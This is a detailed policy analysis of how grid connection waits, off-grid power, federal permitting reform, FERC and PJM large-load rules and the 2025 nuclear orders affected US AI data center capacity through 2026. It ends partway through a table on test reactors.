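| Value of computing per year | $16.0 billion | $6.7 billion |
| Grid power as a share of that | 3% | 7% |
| Off-grid power as a share of that | 15% | 35% |
| Gain from opening three years early, after paying for off-grid power | $41 billion | $13 billion |

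If the off-grid system takes two years to build and the grid connection takes five, the company gets three extra years of computing but then pays about $1.9 billion a year more for electricity. Before discounting, the higher bills would take almost 22 years to cancel out the gain at $2.40 an hour, or about 7 years at $1.00. The company could also stop paying most of the premium by switching to the grid when the connection is ready.

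This slightly overstates the cost of waiting. Putting 763,000 more H100s on the rental market would surely lower rental prices, which also fall as better chips come out. A company that has not yet bought its chips loses less by waiting, because it keeps its money and can buy newer ones later. Nadella's situation was worse because Microsoft already owned the chips.

Power looks more significant when compared with the chips' purchase price instead of their potential revenue. Epoch AI's typical figure is $30 billion per gigawatt for the whole site. If two-thirds of that is spent on chips and other equipment that lasts five years, the equipment costs $4 billion a year. Grid power would add 12% to that, and off-grid power 59%. Expensive power therefore adds a real cost, but companies that expect high revenue from their chips have good reason to pay it. PJM's record capacity prices matter even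 less to them, since $325 per megawatt-day comes to only $119 million a year for a gigawatt.

Newkirk and colleagues found that the grid was usually the cheapest source of power across the United States if they ignored the wait for a connection. When they counted the computing lost during that wait, an off-grid system of solar and batteries became cheapest in 85% of locations. The system runs entirely on direct current to avoid conversion losses. In the median location, a company would prefer it to the grid if an hour on one of its chips was worth more than $1.61.

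### Ways around the grid

On-site power, generated at or beside the data center, was the fastest workaround. Ostrovsky gives the example of xAI, which brought a 140-megawatt data center online in 122 days by installing gas turbines. In *How AI Labs Are Solving the Power Crisis*, Pandey, Eliahou Ontiveros and Patel (2025) write that AI companies were getting around the grid with on-site gas, and that the main options were turbines, piston engines and fuel cells. They had forecast that US AI would need over 28 gigawatts by 2026, up from about 3 gigawatts in 2023.

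Not every company could get gas power that quickly. By February 2025 the leading American turbine maker, GE Vernova, had a backlog of roughly ten years, according to Mother Jones (2025). A company that got turbines early could open a data center in months, but one that ordered later might wait as long for turbines as for a grid connection. Newkirk and colleagues assume a new gas plant takes about four years, or three if things go unusually well. In the three-year case, gas becomes the cheapest option in about 35% of locations. Turbines also pollute the air. Researchers at the University of Tennessee found that nitrogen dioxide levels spiked in Memphis neighborhoods near xAI's site after the turbines went in.

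Solar power with batteries does best in Newkirk and colleagues' model mainly because it takes only 24 months. Even so, a project started in January 2025 would open in January 2027, so this was a good plan for later years but could add almost nothing to computing capacity in 2026. Batteries alone don't solve the problem either, because they run down after a few hours.

Flexible demand looks much cheaper in theory. Researchers at Duke University estimated that the existing US grid could serve nearly 100 gigawatts more if new large users cut their yearly consumption by 0.5%. The Council on Foreign Relations (CFR) notes that this would require no new power plants or grid upgrades. Ostrovsky gives a figure of 76 gigawatts for a 0.25% cut. A 0.5% cut is equivalent to shutting a site down for 44 hours a year, which would cost the 1-gigawatt site above about $80 million in lost computing, compared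 with $16 billion for a year's delay.

As Ostrovsky says, if data centers could easily connect sooner by agreeing to cut their demand when needed, they would already be doing it. The utility has to trust the site to cut demand at the right moment, and the rules have to allow a connection on those terms. In July 2026, PJM was still preparing to ask federal regulators to let large loads connect sooner on this basis, which was too late to help most sites in its region in 2026.

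Companies can also build elsewhere, since training doesn't require the fast responses that make it useful to be near users. Qu and colleagues modeled a world in which companies put new data centers wherever energy, water, land and fiber-optic links were favorable. In the model, this brought more than 95% of the delayed capacity into use in 2030 and lowered construction costs by 44–47%. Canada, the Nordic countries and the Arabian Peninsula were among the best locations. The model optimizes locations globally and leaves out the time companies would need to change plans already in progress. A smaller move within the United States, from Northern Virginia to East Texas or Georgia, might save two to four years, based on the figures above, for a company that had not yet started building.

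When no single place has enough power for a training run, a company can spread the run over several sites and use less power at each, though every site still needs its own power connection. Google DeepMind has already trained models across multiple campuses, according to Epoch AI. Microsoft is connecting several of its Fairwater buildings, which will have over 2 gigawatts in total, according to Dwarkesh Podcast's *Satya Nadella — How Microsoft is preparing for AGI*.

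### Chips, memory and money

Power would matter less if companies had also been short of chips. Nadella said in late 2025 that Microsoft wasn't. Epoch AI had earlier expected companies to get the chips and capital they needed but thought they might run into power constraints by 2030, according to PYMNTS's *AI Supercomputers May Run Into Power Constraints by 2030*. By February 2026, however, Amazon was listing memory chip supply among the risks to its outlook. AI processors need memory, so a shortage can delay a site that has plenty of power.

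Total chip sales don't show whether chips or electricity was scarcer. Epoch AI estimates that all the AI chips sold as of 2025 would need about 30 gigawatts, but some of those chips may have been in storage. Microsoft's purchases are slightly better evidence. In mid-2026 the company was still spending most of its capex on short-lived assets, mainly processors. It probably wouldn't have kept buying them at that rate if it expected most of them to sit unused.

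The binding constraint can also differ from site to site, with power late at one and memory at another, even within the same company.

Capital was the least likely of these to hold back the hyperscalers. Amazon, Alphabet and Meta all raised the bottom of their 2026 spending ranges during the year, which companies short of money wouldn't do. Money may have mattered more for AI developers that depend on outside investors, since they have to raise funds for a data center before they can connect it to power.

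### Where and when power set the pace

Electricity most clearly held back data centers that needed a large new grid connection in Northern Virginia, throughout 2025 and 2026, and in AEP Ohio's territory while the pause there lasted. The best evidence that it held back Microsoft is from late 2025, when the company had chips but not enough powered buildings to put them in. Late deliveries by other firms were still holding Microsoft back in October 2026, but those firms could have been late for reasons other than power.

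The grid would have limited xAI's first Memphis site, but turbines removed that limit within months. The evidence is less clear for the large sites that were already under construction in early 2025. OpenAI's Abilene site had 0.3 gigawatts in operation by April 2026, according to Epoch AI, which had expected it to reach 1 gigawatt that July. Late power could explain the gap, but so could late chips or slow construction.

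A power shortage also doesn't have to slow frontier training by the same amount, because a company can use the power it has to train its next model first and make customers wait, though it would lose some revenue.

Government help could hardly have gotten the slowest sites connected to the grid by the end of 2026. A data center that requested a connection in Northern Virginia in January 2025 and faced a five-year wait would get power in 2030, so a policy would have had to cut the wait by more than three years.

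## Did faster federal permitting get data centers built sooner?

Federal permitting reform probably added very little frontier computing capacity by the end of 2026. Many data centers need few or no federal permits, so reform can't save them much time. Agencies were also still implementing Trump's July 2025 order in spring 2026, and the permitting law came only in December 2026. The law could matter more in later years, mainly by getting power plants and transmission lines built sooner.

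### Who issues the permits

A guide to data-center permitting on Mondaq lists the approvals that a large site may need. These are the main ones.

| Approval | When a data center needs it | Who usually decides |
|---|---|---|
| Zoning, building and grading | Almost always | City or county |
| Air permit | Its generators or turbines emit enough pollution | State agency, under the federal Clean Air Act |
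| Wastewater and stormwater permits | It discharges cooling water or runoff | State agency, under the federal Clean Water Act |
| Wetlands permit | Construction puts soil or rubble into protected waters | Army Corps of Engineers |
| Endangered species consultation | A federal decision may affect a protected species | The deciding agency, with the Interior or Commerce Department |
| NEPA review | A federal agency has to approve, fund or carry out the project | That agency |

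The federal government can change the rules for air and water permits, but it often doesn't handle the applications. It has even less influence over zoning, where much of the local opposition to data centers takes place.

Under the National Environmental Policy Act of 1969 (NEPA), a federal agency must study a project's environmental effects before approving, funding or carrying out the project. It can skip the study if the project falls under a categorical exclusion, a type of action that normally has no significant effect. Otherwise it writes either a fairly short environmental assessment or a full environmental impact statement. Full statements took 4.5 years on average, and a quarter took more than six, according to a White House report that TechInformed cites.

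Many data centers never need a NEPA review, so those figures make NEPA look like a bigger obstacle to AI than it is. Suppose a company buys farmland in Ohio, pays for everything itself, avoids wetlands and buys its power from the local utility. The county approves the zoning and a state agency issues the air permit. No federal agency has a decision to make, so NEPA doesn't apply and faster reviews would save the company no time. The company could need a review if it built on a wetland, which would require a permit from the Army Corps of Engineers, or if it leased federal land.

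Federal permits can still delay a site like the one in Ohio if its utility needs approval for a new gas pipeline or transmission line.

### What came of the July 2025 order

Under the text of Trump's order in the Federal Register, a facility must need more than 100 megawatts of new load to count as a data center project, and that alone is enough to qualify. Summaries often list $500 million of committed capital as another way to qualify, but that threshold makes no difference for data centers. A site that large would cost about $3 billion anyway at Epoch AI's typical price. The threshold matters for projects that supply data centers, such as power lines and chip factories. Cabinet secretaries can also add projects of their choice.

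Agencies turned the order into practice slowly and unevenly.

| Part of the order | What followed |
|---|---|
| NEPA exclusions | White House guidance in April 2026 |
| Federal aid below half of a project's cost | The order itself created the presumption against review |
| FAST-41 fast track | First data center admitted with full status on April 2, 2026 |
| Clean Air Act | Web page of guidance in December 2025, proposed rule on May 11, 2026 |
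| Clean Water Act | Army review of permits due by January 19, 2026 |
| Reuse of polluted land | Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) guidance in January 2026 |

Mondaq's account runs to May 2026 and mentions only one data center that had used any of these. It is the site that joined the fast track, which the account doesn't name.

The NEPA exclusions could have helped soonest. Agencies had ten days, until August 2, 2025, to list existing exclusions that might fit data centers, and they could have started using them long before the April guidance. But an exclusion helps only a project that would otherwise need a NEPA review.

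The presumption about federal aid is even narrower. NEPA already exempted loans and grants when the agency had little control over how the recipient used the money. Under Trump's order, agencies presume they lack such control if they pay for less than 50% of a project. The developer of a $3 billion site could therefore borrow almost $1.5 billion from the government, and the loan would probably not trigger a review. This did little for Amazon or Meta, which were not relying on federal loans to build. A developer that also needed a wetlands permit could still face a review because of that permit.

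The changes to water permitting depended on whether the Army created a nationwide permit for data centers. Such a permit would approve a class of minor work in advance, so developers could avoid a full individual application. It would help only sites that fill in streams or wetlands.

The air-permit changes could reach far more projects, because even a data center on private land usually has backup generators and may have gas turbines. In May 2026, EPA proposed letting developers start construction before they had their air permits, but the proposal has no effect until the agency finalizes it. Even if it had taken effect immediately, developers would have had less than eight months to open a site in 2026, too little time for most large ones.

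### The fast track and the 25% claim

FAST-41, a federal program created by a 2015 transportation law, coordinates the agencies that review a large project. The Permitting Council, which runs the program, publishes a schedule for each project on a public dashboard. The program doesn't exempt projects from review, and it offers little to those that need no federal permits. The first data center to get full status got it more than eight months after Trump signed the order. It then had less than nine months to get its remaining permits, finish construction and open by the end of 2026, so it is very unlikely to have added computing capacity that year.

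The Federal Permitting Council now treats a data center, its power plant and its transmission line as one project and runs the work in parallel. Agencies had traditionally handled them as three separate projects, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Federal Permitting Council Introduces Faster Data Center Permitting Process* (2026). In February 2026 the Council's executive director, Emily Domenech, claimed that the new approach saved 25% of the time per project.

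Domenech made the claim at an industry conference, and the article gives no sample or baseline. The 25% could come from finished reviews or from comparing planned schedules with older ones. It can't come from data centers that had gone through the full fast track, because the first one didn't enter it until two months later. The article mentions only one data center project, a geothermal one in California that the Council was about to work on.

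Running reviews in parallel should save some time, so the claim is plausible. But saving 25% of permitting time doesn't mean opening 25% sooner. If a developer applies for its permits and its power at the same time and can't build without the permits, then roughly:

time to open = the longer of (permitting + construction) and (wait for power)

A hypothetical site that needs 24 months of permitting and 18 months of construction would take 42 months. Cutting the permitting time by a quarter would reduce the total to 36 months. The site would then open six months sooner if grid power were available after three years, but no sooner if it took five, as in parts of Northern Virginia. The California project might gain more than most because its power plant also needs permits.

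### What the December 2026 law changed

The permitting law gives agencies two years to finish an environmental impact statement and one year for an environmental assessment. Congress had already set both deadlines in 2023, as the energy trade group BCSE notes.

The new law adds deadlines before and after the review. In the version that senators introduced in September, an agency has 60 days to check that an application is complete and another 60 to choose the level of review, according to National Law Review's *Senate Permitting Bill Would Reshape Environmental Permitting And Reviews* (2026). After the review, the agency usually has 120 days to decide, according to Contractor's *House Passes Bipartisan Permitting Reform Bill*. If these periods and the review ran one after another, a project that needed a full statement would get its decision about two years and eight months after applying.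 That is much faster than the old average of 4.5 years, partly because of the 2023 deadlines.

Agencies can miss deadlines, so enforcement matters too. National Law Review's *Senate Negotiators Reach Agreement on Permitting Reform Text* (2026) lists penalties for late agencies in the introduced bill, including travel restrictions. Developers could also ask a court to make an agency act.

Opponents of a project now have 150 days to sue over its federal approval, down from six years for NEPA cases. Bookbinder (2026), in *Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act of 2026*, strongly criticizes the bill but doesn't consider this change very important, because plaintiffs already try to file as quickly as they can. The shorter window may still help developers whose lenders worry about a late lawsuit.

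The bill's limits on courts are probably more important. Under the bill as introduced, a court that finds a flaw in a NEPA review would normally send the review back to the agency but leave the project's approval in force. National Law Review's *Senate Permitting Reform Would Reshape NEPA Review* (2026) adds that a court couldn't issue a preliminary injunction if the alleged violation concerned only NEPA. A developer could therefore keep building while the agency corrected the review.

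Lawsuits delay projects by nearly four years on average, according to *Federal Permitting Reform in the 119th Congress*, a document from the Office of Rep. Scott Peters that argues for reform. If that is roughly right, these limits could save some projects a lot of time. But they don't help data centers that need no federal approval, because there is no approval to challenge in court.

Another part of the law could slow building. It requires FERC to change transmission prices so that data centers pay their share of the existing grid and the extra costs they cause. The rule applies to data centers above 20 megawatts, according to TechRadar's *US AI data centers over 20MW could now cover more grid costs* (2026), so it covers much smaller sites than Trump's order does.

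The largest developers can probably afford this, because in the earlier 1-gigawatt example grid power costs only about 3% of the computing's value. Smaller companies with less valuable work might build less. Some data centers may also avoid the charges through an exemption. Senators failed to pass an amendment that would have tightened it, according to Holland & Knight's *Senate Passes Bipartisan Permitting Reform Package; House Action Is Next* (2026).

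### Why the law came too late for 2026

Trump signed the law on December 3, and federal agencies then had to write the procedures to carry it out. The introduced bill gave them 180 days to revise their NEPA rules, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act (BAAJA) of 2026* (2026). Counting from the signing, that deadline falls on June 1, 2027. A data center that opened in December 2026 must have received its permits and finished most of its construction before the law existed.

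Companies could have started projects early because they expected the law to pass, but they had little reason to be confident. The investment firm TD Cowen put the bill's chances of passing at 40% before the November election and 25% afterwards, according to The Standard's *US Congress gets first post-'Blue Wave' crack at data centers*. The text became public only on September 30, so a company that started a project that day would have had three months to get a data center running by the end of the year.

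### What it could change later

Most of the later benefit would come through the power supply. The Institute for Progress' *How the Permitting Deal Works* (2026), a favorable guide to the bill, describes energy infrastructure as the bill's main focus. The bill gives FERC more authority to approve certain interstate transmission lines when states don't act. If new lines normally take four to eight years to permit and build, one started in 2027 would be ready between 2031 and 2035. Even if the bill saved two years, the earliest would open in 2029.

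The savings also depend on having enough people to do the reviews. A deadline can push an agency to work faster, but it doesn't add staff. The Federation of American Scientists' *Build a Better BAAJA* (2026) argues that Congress has to give agencies more money if it wants them to do permitting well.

Administration officials forecast that the law could bring $1.5 trillion of new energy investment, according to Neenan. The White House Council of Economic Advisers estimated that it could add up to half a percentage point to annual economic growth. Neenan notes that earlier growth estimates for other policies had not come true. The $1.5 trillion covers energy in general, so it doesn't show how much power would go to AI. It may also include projects that companies would have built anyway.

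Many critics objected on environmental grounds. WXXI News' *Senate passes bipartisan energy bill amid environmental concerns* (2026) reports that the Sierra Club and the National Wildlife Federation opposed the bill because they expected it to weaken environmental accountability. Tribal groups objected to changes in historic-preservation reviews. The Senate restored some of the tribes' role in those reviews, but Holland & Knight concludes that agencies would still involve tribes only after making their initial findings.

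Bookbinder mainly objected that the bill would lock in the terms of federal permits, so that no later government could make them stricter. He wrote in October about the introduced version. Senators later narrowed this protection to projects with final approval, and the House-passed text allows exceptions for fraud, violations of law and immediate dangers to health or the environment. The protection could make long projects less risky for developers, since a new administration would find it harder to revoke a permit during construction.

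Some people opposed the law because they agreed with the administration that it would get data centers built faster. The environmentalist Bill McKibben thought it would be ironic for Congress to make data centers easier to build just after an election in which voters had shown their anger about them.

Others doubted that the law would help all kinds of power. Senator Jeff Merkley of Oregon predicted a large increase in natural gas for data centers, while Trump could still obstruct transmission for renewable energy. *Trump signs landmark energy permitting bill into law* (Geman, 2026) reports similar fears among environmental groups, although the renewable energy industry supported the law. If Merkley is right, the law would mostly help gas plants, and faster permits would not shorten the long wait for turbines.

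## Did federal energy policy bring power to data centers sooner?

Federal energy policy probably brought little or no extra power to frontier AI data centers by the end of 2026. The main effort, which began in October 2025, was to make grid operators connect large loads faster. But PJM, the operator with the most data centers waiting, asked that its new rules not take effect until March 2027. One operator in the central states offered a faster type of connection from July 2026. The Energy Department could act sooner by keeping old power plants open, but this only preserved existing supply and did not connect new customers.

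### From one national rule to six regional ones

On October 23, 2025, Energy Secretary Chris Wright asked FERC to write a national rule for connecting loads above about 20 megawatts. According to the law firm Foley, his 14 principles included standard studies and deposits, joint applications from a data center and a power plant, and flexible terms for sites willing to cut their power use. Large loads would pay the full cost of the grid upgrades they needed.

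FERC had historically declined to regulate how loads connect to the grid, partly because US law splits authority over electricity between FERC and the states. A data center is usually a retail customer of its local utility, which gets transmission service for it from the grid operator. FERC regulates the transmission service. States decide where the site can go, whether and how the utility serves it, what it pays at retail, and whether the state has enough power. A national rule risked exceeding FERC's authority and losing in court, as the law firm Balch & Bingham (2026) explains. PJM (2025) told FERC that a federal process deserved more study, but it also wanted FERC to respect the outcome of PJM's own talks with states and companies.

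In April 2026 FERC promised to act by the end of June, according to POWER magazine's *FERC Sets June Deadline to Rewrite Large-Load Grid Rules*. On June 18 it issued six orders instead of a national rule. Each order required a regional grid operator to defend its tariff (the prices and terms for using its grid) or explain how to fix it. The six operators serve about 200 million Americans. FERC only encouraged utilities in other regions, including those in Georgia, to make similar changes, according to the energy think tank RMI.

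The operators had until mid-August to respond, but they could ask for up to 90 more days to prepare their own proposals. Four of the six, including PJM, filed on November 16, almost exactly when the longest extension would have run out.

In its order to PJM, FERC (2026) also asked for a transition period to protect deals that data centers had already made or nearly finished. Most sites that connected in 2026 must have had such deals well before the new rules were drafted, so the orders could hardly have sped up their connections.

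### PJM's two attempts

PJM's first plan covered data centers that arrived before the power plants to supply them. Utilities would have had to bring new capacity at least equal to the peak demand of their new large loads. In an emergency, PJM would have told the areas of utilities that fell short to cut demand first, according to the American Public Power Association. Each area's cut would have been proportional to its shortfall. If one area had 400 megawatts of new data centers without matching supply and another had 100, a 250-megawatt cut would have meant 200 from the first and 50 from the second.

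PJM argued that existing customers should not lose power because of new ones. POWER magazine reports that Christopher Pilong, PJM's senior director of operations planning, described the cuts as "a new step, at PJM's disposal, prior to impacting existing customers". PJM would have made the cuts even before calling on customers it pays to reduce their use.

On October 9, FERC rejected most of PJM's large load interconnection plan, finding that it intruded on state authority and might be discriminatory (Howland 2026, *FERC rejects most of PJM's large load interconnection plan*). PJM could keep only a registry of large loads. FERC commissioner David Rosner agreed that data centers without critical functions should lose power before ordinary customers, but he wanted state regulators to write that rule (Fox 32 Chicago, *Feds reject parts of plan aimed at protecting Chicago electricity customers*).

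It's unclear whether the rejection slowed data centers or helped them. The plan might have made utilities more willing to connect a site before enough power plants were ready, but it would also have imposed a condition on new sites. FERC had separately denied a complaint from PJM's market monitor, an independent watchdog, about whether PJM could turn large loads away (RTO Insider). The rejection had little effect on 2026 either way, since PJM's board had announced the plan only in late July.

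In its second attempt, filed on November 16, PJM proposed studying data centers and power plants together in a 12-month process. PJM claims in the filing that this "should be twice as fast as the current process", according to The Vanguard USA's *PJM Files Fast Energization Plan for Large Loads at FERC*. But PJM can't start the new process until it has made enough progress with applications under the current one.

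| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| October 23, 2025 | Wright asks FERC for a national rule |
| June 18, 2026 | FERC issues its six orders |
| October 9, 2026 | FERC rejects most of PJM's first plan |
| November 16, 2026 | PJM files its second plan |
| March 16, 2027 | Start date PJM requested for new kinds of grid service |
| Late November 2027 | PJM expects to open the faster study process to applications |
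| Late 2028 | First 12-month study would end |

The last date is simply twelve months after the one before it, and a site that needed new lines or transformers would still have to wait for them. The Spokesman-Review's *U.S. acts to accelerate power grid hook-ups for AI data centers* described the aim of FERC's June orders as handling requests within 90 days, a quarter of the time PJM's proposed study would take.

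The new kinds of service could help sooner, because they let a site connect early if it agrees to cut its use when the grid is short of power. A customer would have to respond within five minutes. According to Holland & Knight's *RTOs/ISOs Answer FERC's Large-Load Orders* (2026), the first failure would mean a 120-day suspension and the second would end the service. The 1-gigawatt site in the earlier example, whose computing was worth $16 billion a year, would lose about $5 billion during a 120-day suspension unless it had its own power. A company would therefore probably want batteries or generators on site before accepting these terms, and installing them would use up some of the time saved.

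### What the other regions offered

The other five operators used many of the same tools but made different demands.

| Grid operator | Main proposal for large loads | Condition or cost |
|---|---|---|
| Southwest Power Pool (SPP), central states | Price-based service beside its existing early connection | Cuts use when power is expensive |
| MISO, Midwest and parts of the South | Several related filings | Standard cost agreements and financial security |
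| New York | Firm, non-firm and zero-withdrawal service | Security for upgrade costs |
| California | Temporary flexible connection | Local utilities stay in charge |
| New England | Firm service | Customer must bring new power supply |

(Source: Holland & Knight.)

SPP was the furthest ahead. Since July 1, 2026, it has offered a conditional service that lets a large load connect for up to seven years without a guarantee of power at all times. Climate Solutions Law (2026) reports that all 65 SPP utilities with reserve obligations met them that summer, and that the eastern part of the system had about 5,750 megawatts more capacity than required.

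SPP's service is the most plausible way a federal decision could have brought a data center online sooner in 2026. A company with a finished building in Oklahoma or Kansas could in principle have used it within months. FERC deserves some credit because it had to approve the service, but SPP designed it. It is unclear whether any frontier AI site connected this way before the end of the year. SPP was still working out how quickly customers on the service would have to reduce their power use.

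SPP's newer proposal looks much less useful for AI. It would cut customers' grid power to zero whenever the local price went above $25 per megawatt-hour, or 2.5 cents per kilowatt-hour. The 1-gigawatt site above produces about $1.83 of computing per kilowatt-hour, so its owner would much rather pay several times the normal price than shut down. The service would suit the site only if it had another source of power.

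### More connections to the same power plants

A connection process, however fast, only sets the rules for who may draw power and on what terms. If a region already needs all its power plants on the hottest afternoon of the year, connecting another data center means building more supply, accepting a higher risk of blackouts, or having some customers use less power.

In June, FERC also gave each grid operator 30 days to report how it would find enough generation for large loads. PJM had forecast that peak demand would grow by 32 gigawatts from 2024 to 2030, with 30 of those coming from data centers. That growth averages over 5 gigawatts a year, but new plants and upgrades had added only about half a gigawatt to PJM's latest capacity auction. In its response, PJM (2026) described talks on several ways to add plants faster.

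Some of those efforts had begun, but none could supply much power in 2026. On June 9, FERC approved a fast track for up to ten large power-plant projects a year in PJM's region. PJM opened it on July 31 and aimed to reach connection agreements within ten months, according to The Electricity Forum's *PJM Opens Fast Track for Large Generation to Ease Transmission Bottlenecks*. On that schedule, a plant that applied on the first day would get its agreement around the end of May 2027. SPP's similar program had 36 projects totaling about 13.3 gigawatts. Their agreements were expected in September 2026, and the projects then had to be financed and built.

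PJM also planned a one-time purchase of up to 6,831 megawatts of new capacity to cover the shortfall in its latest auction. It wanted to open bidding on September 30, but on September 29 FERC suspended the plan until February 28, 2027. The National Law Review's *FERC Suspends PJM's Reliability Backstop Auction* explains that FERC accepted much of the design but questioned how PJM would divide the costs. Sellers would have until the year starting in June 2032 to get their plants running. At the maximum average price of $555 per megawatt-day, the full purchase would cost about $1.4 billion a year.

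A separate change, effective April 16, 2026, let the owner of a power plant built beside a data center in PJM ask for limited operation before all the plant's grid upgrades were finished, according to The National Law Review's *FERC Provides Further Guidance on Co-Located Load Interconnection*. This could save months, but only for a plant already close to completion.

Federal policy also worked against getting power to data centers sooner. On the day FERC issued its six orders, the administration paid $765 million to end offshore wind leases (Stan, 2026, *FERC fast-tracks data centre grid connections*).

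### Emergency orders, loans and Speed to Power

The Federal Power Act lets the energy secretary order a plant to run in an emergency, so the Energy Department could keep existing plants open without waiting for new plants or new tariffs. In May 2025, Energy Secretary Chris Wright ordered two plants that were days from closing to keep running: the 1,420-megawatt J.H. Campbell coal plant in Michigan, and 760 megawatts of oil and gas units at Eddystone, near Philadelphia. He renewed both orders into 2026.

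The orders were expensive. Campbell's owner, Consumers Energy, reported a net cost of $80 million by the end of September 2025. That is about $430 per megawatt-day, more than the region-wide price in any of PJM's last five auctions.

Together the two plants could supply about two 1-gigawatt data centers. But they were already serving existing customers, so the orders kept supply from falling without adding to it. The orders also didn't reserve the power for data centers or shorten any site's wait for a substation. A site could have benefited if its utility would otherwise have turned it away for lack of generation, but that probably wasn't common in 2025 and 2026, when PJM was still meeting its reserve target. The orders may matter more from June 2027, when PJM's shortfalls begin, if the plants are still running.

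The Department of Energy launched Speed to Power in September 2025 to speed up the development of large power plants and transmission lines. It began by asking companies which projects needed federal help. New transmission lines take years to permit and build, so a line started because of the program could not have carried power to a data center by the end of 2026.

In October 2025 the Department of Energy guaranteed a $1.6 billion loan for the utility American Electric Power to rebuild about 5,000 miles of transmission lines. Upgrading old lines is usually quicker than building new ones, so the work could help data centers in the company's territory within a few years. But a large utility can normally borrow for such work without a guarantee, and this one mainly made the loan cheaper.

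In November 2025 the Department of Energy lent the power company Constellation $1 billion to restart an 835-megawatt reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. Microsoft had agreed to buy the reactor's power in September 2024, and Constellation was already working on the restart, so the loan did not cause the project. Constellation expected to finish in 2027, too late to provide power in 2026. For new gas plants, the main problem is that developers have to wait years for turbines, which cheap federal loans don't solve.

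### Could companies pay to go faster?

In March 2026 the White House announced the Ratepayer Protection Pledge, a voluntary promise that large power users will pay for the generation and grid equipment they need. *Build Fast, Pay Your Way* (Data Center Frontier, 2026) describes major technology companies' commitment to fund grid upgrades and build dedicated power sources. *DOE Presses PJM On Ratepayer Protections From Large Load Costs* (Howland, 2026) lists seven utilities in PJM's region that also joined, including Dominion, which serves Northern Virginia.

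The pledge addresses a real concern about costs. The electricity cooperative Buckeye Power told FERC that about 10 gigawatts of growth in Dominion's area, mostly from data centers, had led to about $12 billion of transmission spending across PJM. Public power companies also warned that their customers could have to cover the costs if the expected data centers never arrived or used less power than planned.

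A data center may be able to get power sooner by paying for it if the utility is delaying work because it might not recover its costs. For example, the utility may order a transformer earlier if the data center guarantees to cover the cost. Companies can easily afford such guarantees, since even at $555 per megawatt-day, capacity would cost a 1-gigawatt site just over 1% of what its computing is worth.

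Paying for new power plants helps less when every company is waiting for the same equipment. If five companies each promise to pay for a new gas plant but the factory can make turbines for only two, the promises mostly affect who gets turbines first. The largest companies might benefit while total computing capacity stays about the same. Requiring customers to bring their own power supply, as New England's grid operator proposed for firm service, could delay a site that would otherwise have connected to the existing grid.

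There is little sign that the pledge got any particular data center connected sooner in 2026, though it may have made the buildout more acceptable to other electricity customers. Hyperscalers had good reasons to pay for their own power even if they had never promised the president they would. The strongest example of a company spending money to get power sooner, xAI's use of gas turbines in Memphis, came before the pledge.

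### The promised fast lane

FERC announced that its June orders were "delivering speed-to-power", and its chairman, Laura Swett, called them historic. James Danly, the deputy energy secretary, had expected FERC to speed up both connections and new generation, according to T&D World's *FERC Targets June 2026 Action on Large Load Interconnection Proceeding*. These were predictions, made before any operator had proposed its new rules.

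Grid operators mostly welcomed the choice of six regional proceedings. Kevin Lanahan, a spokesman for New York's operator, said it gave them flexibility to handle local conditions. Consumer advocates in PJM's region had told FERC that large loads were making power less reliable and more expensive, so they had reason to care more about limits on cost shifting than about faster connections. The new tariffs needed so much negotiation partly because FERC tried to provide both.

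Microsoft and several data-center companies, among others, told FERC they needed clear and consistent rules. But by November they had six sets of proposals, along with separate state rules on retail service and prices. Allsup (2026), in *Data centers aren't getting the federal fast lane they hoped for*, describes a landscape "more fractured than ever". The fragmentation is probably a bigger problem for small developers than for Amazon or Microsoft, which can afford specialists in every region.

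In August, industry experts said that building data centers hadn't become much easier over the past year (Spotlight PA, 2026). Ben Schifman of the Institute for Progress, which generally favors faster building, named local zoning, state and municipal permits, grid connections and supply chains as bigger obstacles than federal permitting. Of these, FERC mainly influences grid connections, and it shares control over them with the states.

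## Did the 2025 nuclear orders matter for AI by 2026?

The four nuclear orders that President Trump signed on May 23, 2025 added practically nothing to AI computing capacity by the end of 2026. They helped several companies start test reactors unusually fast, but those reactors made almost no electricity. AI companies could get far more nuclear power from existing plants, but most of those were already supplying the grid. By the end of November 2026, none of the three closed plants that owners were trying to restart had resumed producing power.

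### What the orders require

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses commercial reactors. In *Ordering the Reform of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (Federal Register, 2025), Trump ordered the agency to decide within 18 months on any application to build and run a new reactor. The NRC charges applicants by the hour, and fixed caps on those fees would enforce the deadline. The agency had until February 23, 2026 to propose its new rules and until November 23 to finish them.

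A separate order, the White House's *Reforming Nuclear Reactor Testing at the Department of Energy* (2025), lets developers test reactors without an NRC license. The Department of Energy can instead authorize reactors that it sufficiently controls and that don't produce commercial power. Trump told the department to set up a pilot program outside the national laboratories, with the goal of bringing at least three reactors to criticality, the point at which a chain reaction sustains itself, by July 4, 2026.

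The order that deals most directly with AI is the Federal Register's *Deploying Advanced Nuclear Reactor Technologies for National Security* (2025). It calls for an Army reactor by September 30, 2028, and for privately funded reactors on Department of Energy sites to power AI and other critical needs. The target date for the first privately funded reactor is November 23, 2027, 30 months after signing, though the department's summary gives October. The department must also set aside at least 20 metric tons of a more concentrated uranium fuel for such projects.

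The White House's *Reinvigorating the Nuclear Industrial Base* (2025) sets a goal of having ten large reactors under construction by 2030. It also calls for 5 gigawatts of additional capacity from upgrades to existing reactors and directs the Energy Department's loan office to favor nuclear projects, including restarts of closed plants.

So even on paper, none of the orders promised a reactor for a data center before late 2027.

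### New rules and permits

Nucleation Capital, an investment firm that tracks nuclear policy, credits the NRC order with prompting 27 planned rulemakings and a final rule known as Part 53. The NRC had until late November 2026 to finish its rules, so a developer could hardly have used many of them that year.

Kovaleski reports in *NRC issues first construction permit in 60 years for Texas reactor* that the NRC issued three construction permits for advanced reactors in 2026. The latest covers four reactors at Long Mott in Texas, and NRC Chairman Ho Nieh said the agency had kept to its 18-month schedule. That is a good sign for later projects. But an 18-month review that ended in late 2026 must have begun around the time Trump signed the orders, so the developer had surely planned the project before then.

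Long Mott also won't do much for AI. It will mainly make steam for a Dow chemical site and send any spare electricity to the grid. The developer still needs a separate operating license before it can load fuel.

### Four reactors and one Nvidia chip

The pilot program produced the quickest results. *The Energy Department Continues to Deliver on President Trump's Directive* (Department of Energy, 2026) reports that four reactors reached criticality by the July 4 deadline, one more than Trump had asked for.

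| Reactor and company | Critical in 2026 | Site | Output beyond the first zero-power test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mark-0, Antares | June 4 | Idaho National Laboratory | Later reactors to make electricity from 2027 |
| Ward 250, Valar Atomics | June 18 | Emery County, Utah | 0.1 MW of heat at first, up to 5 MW of electricity later |
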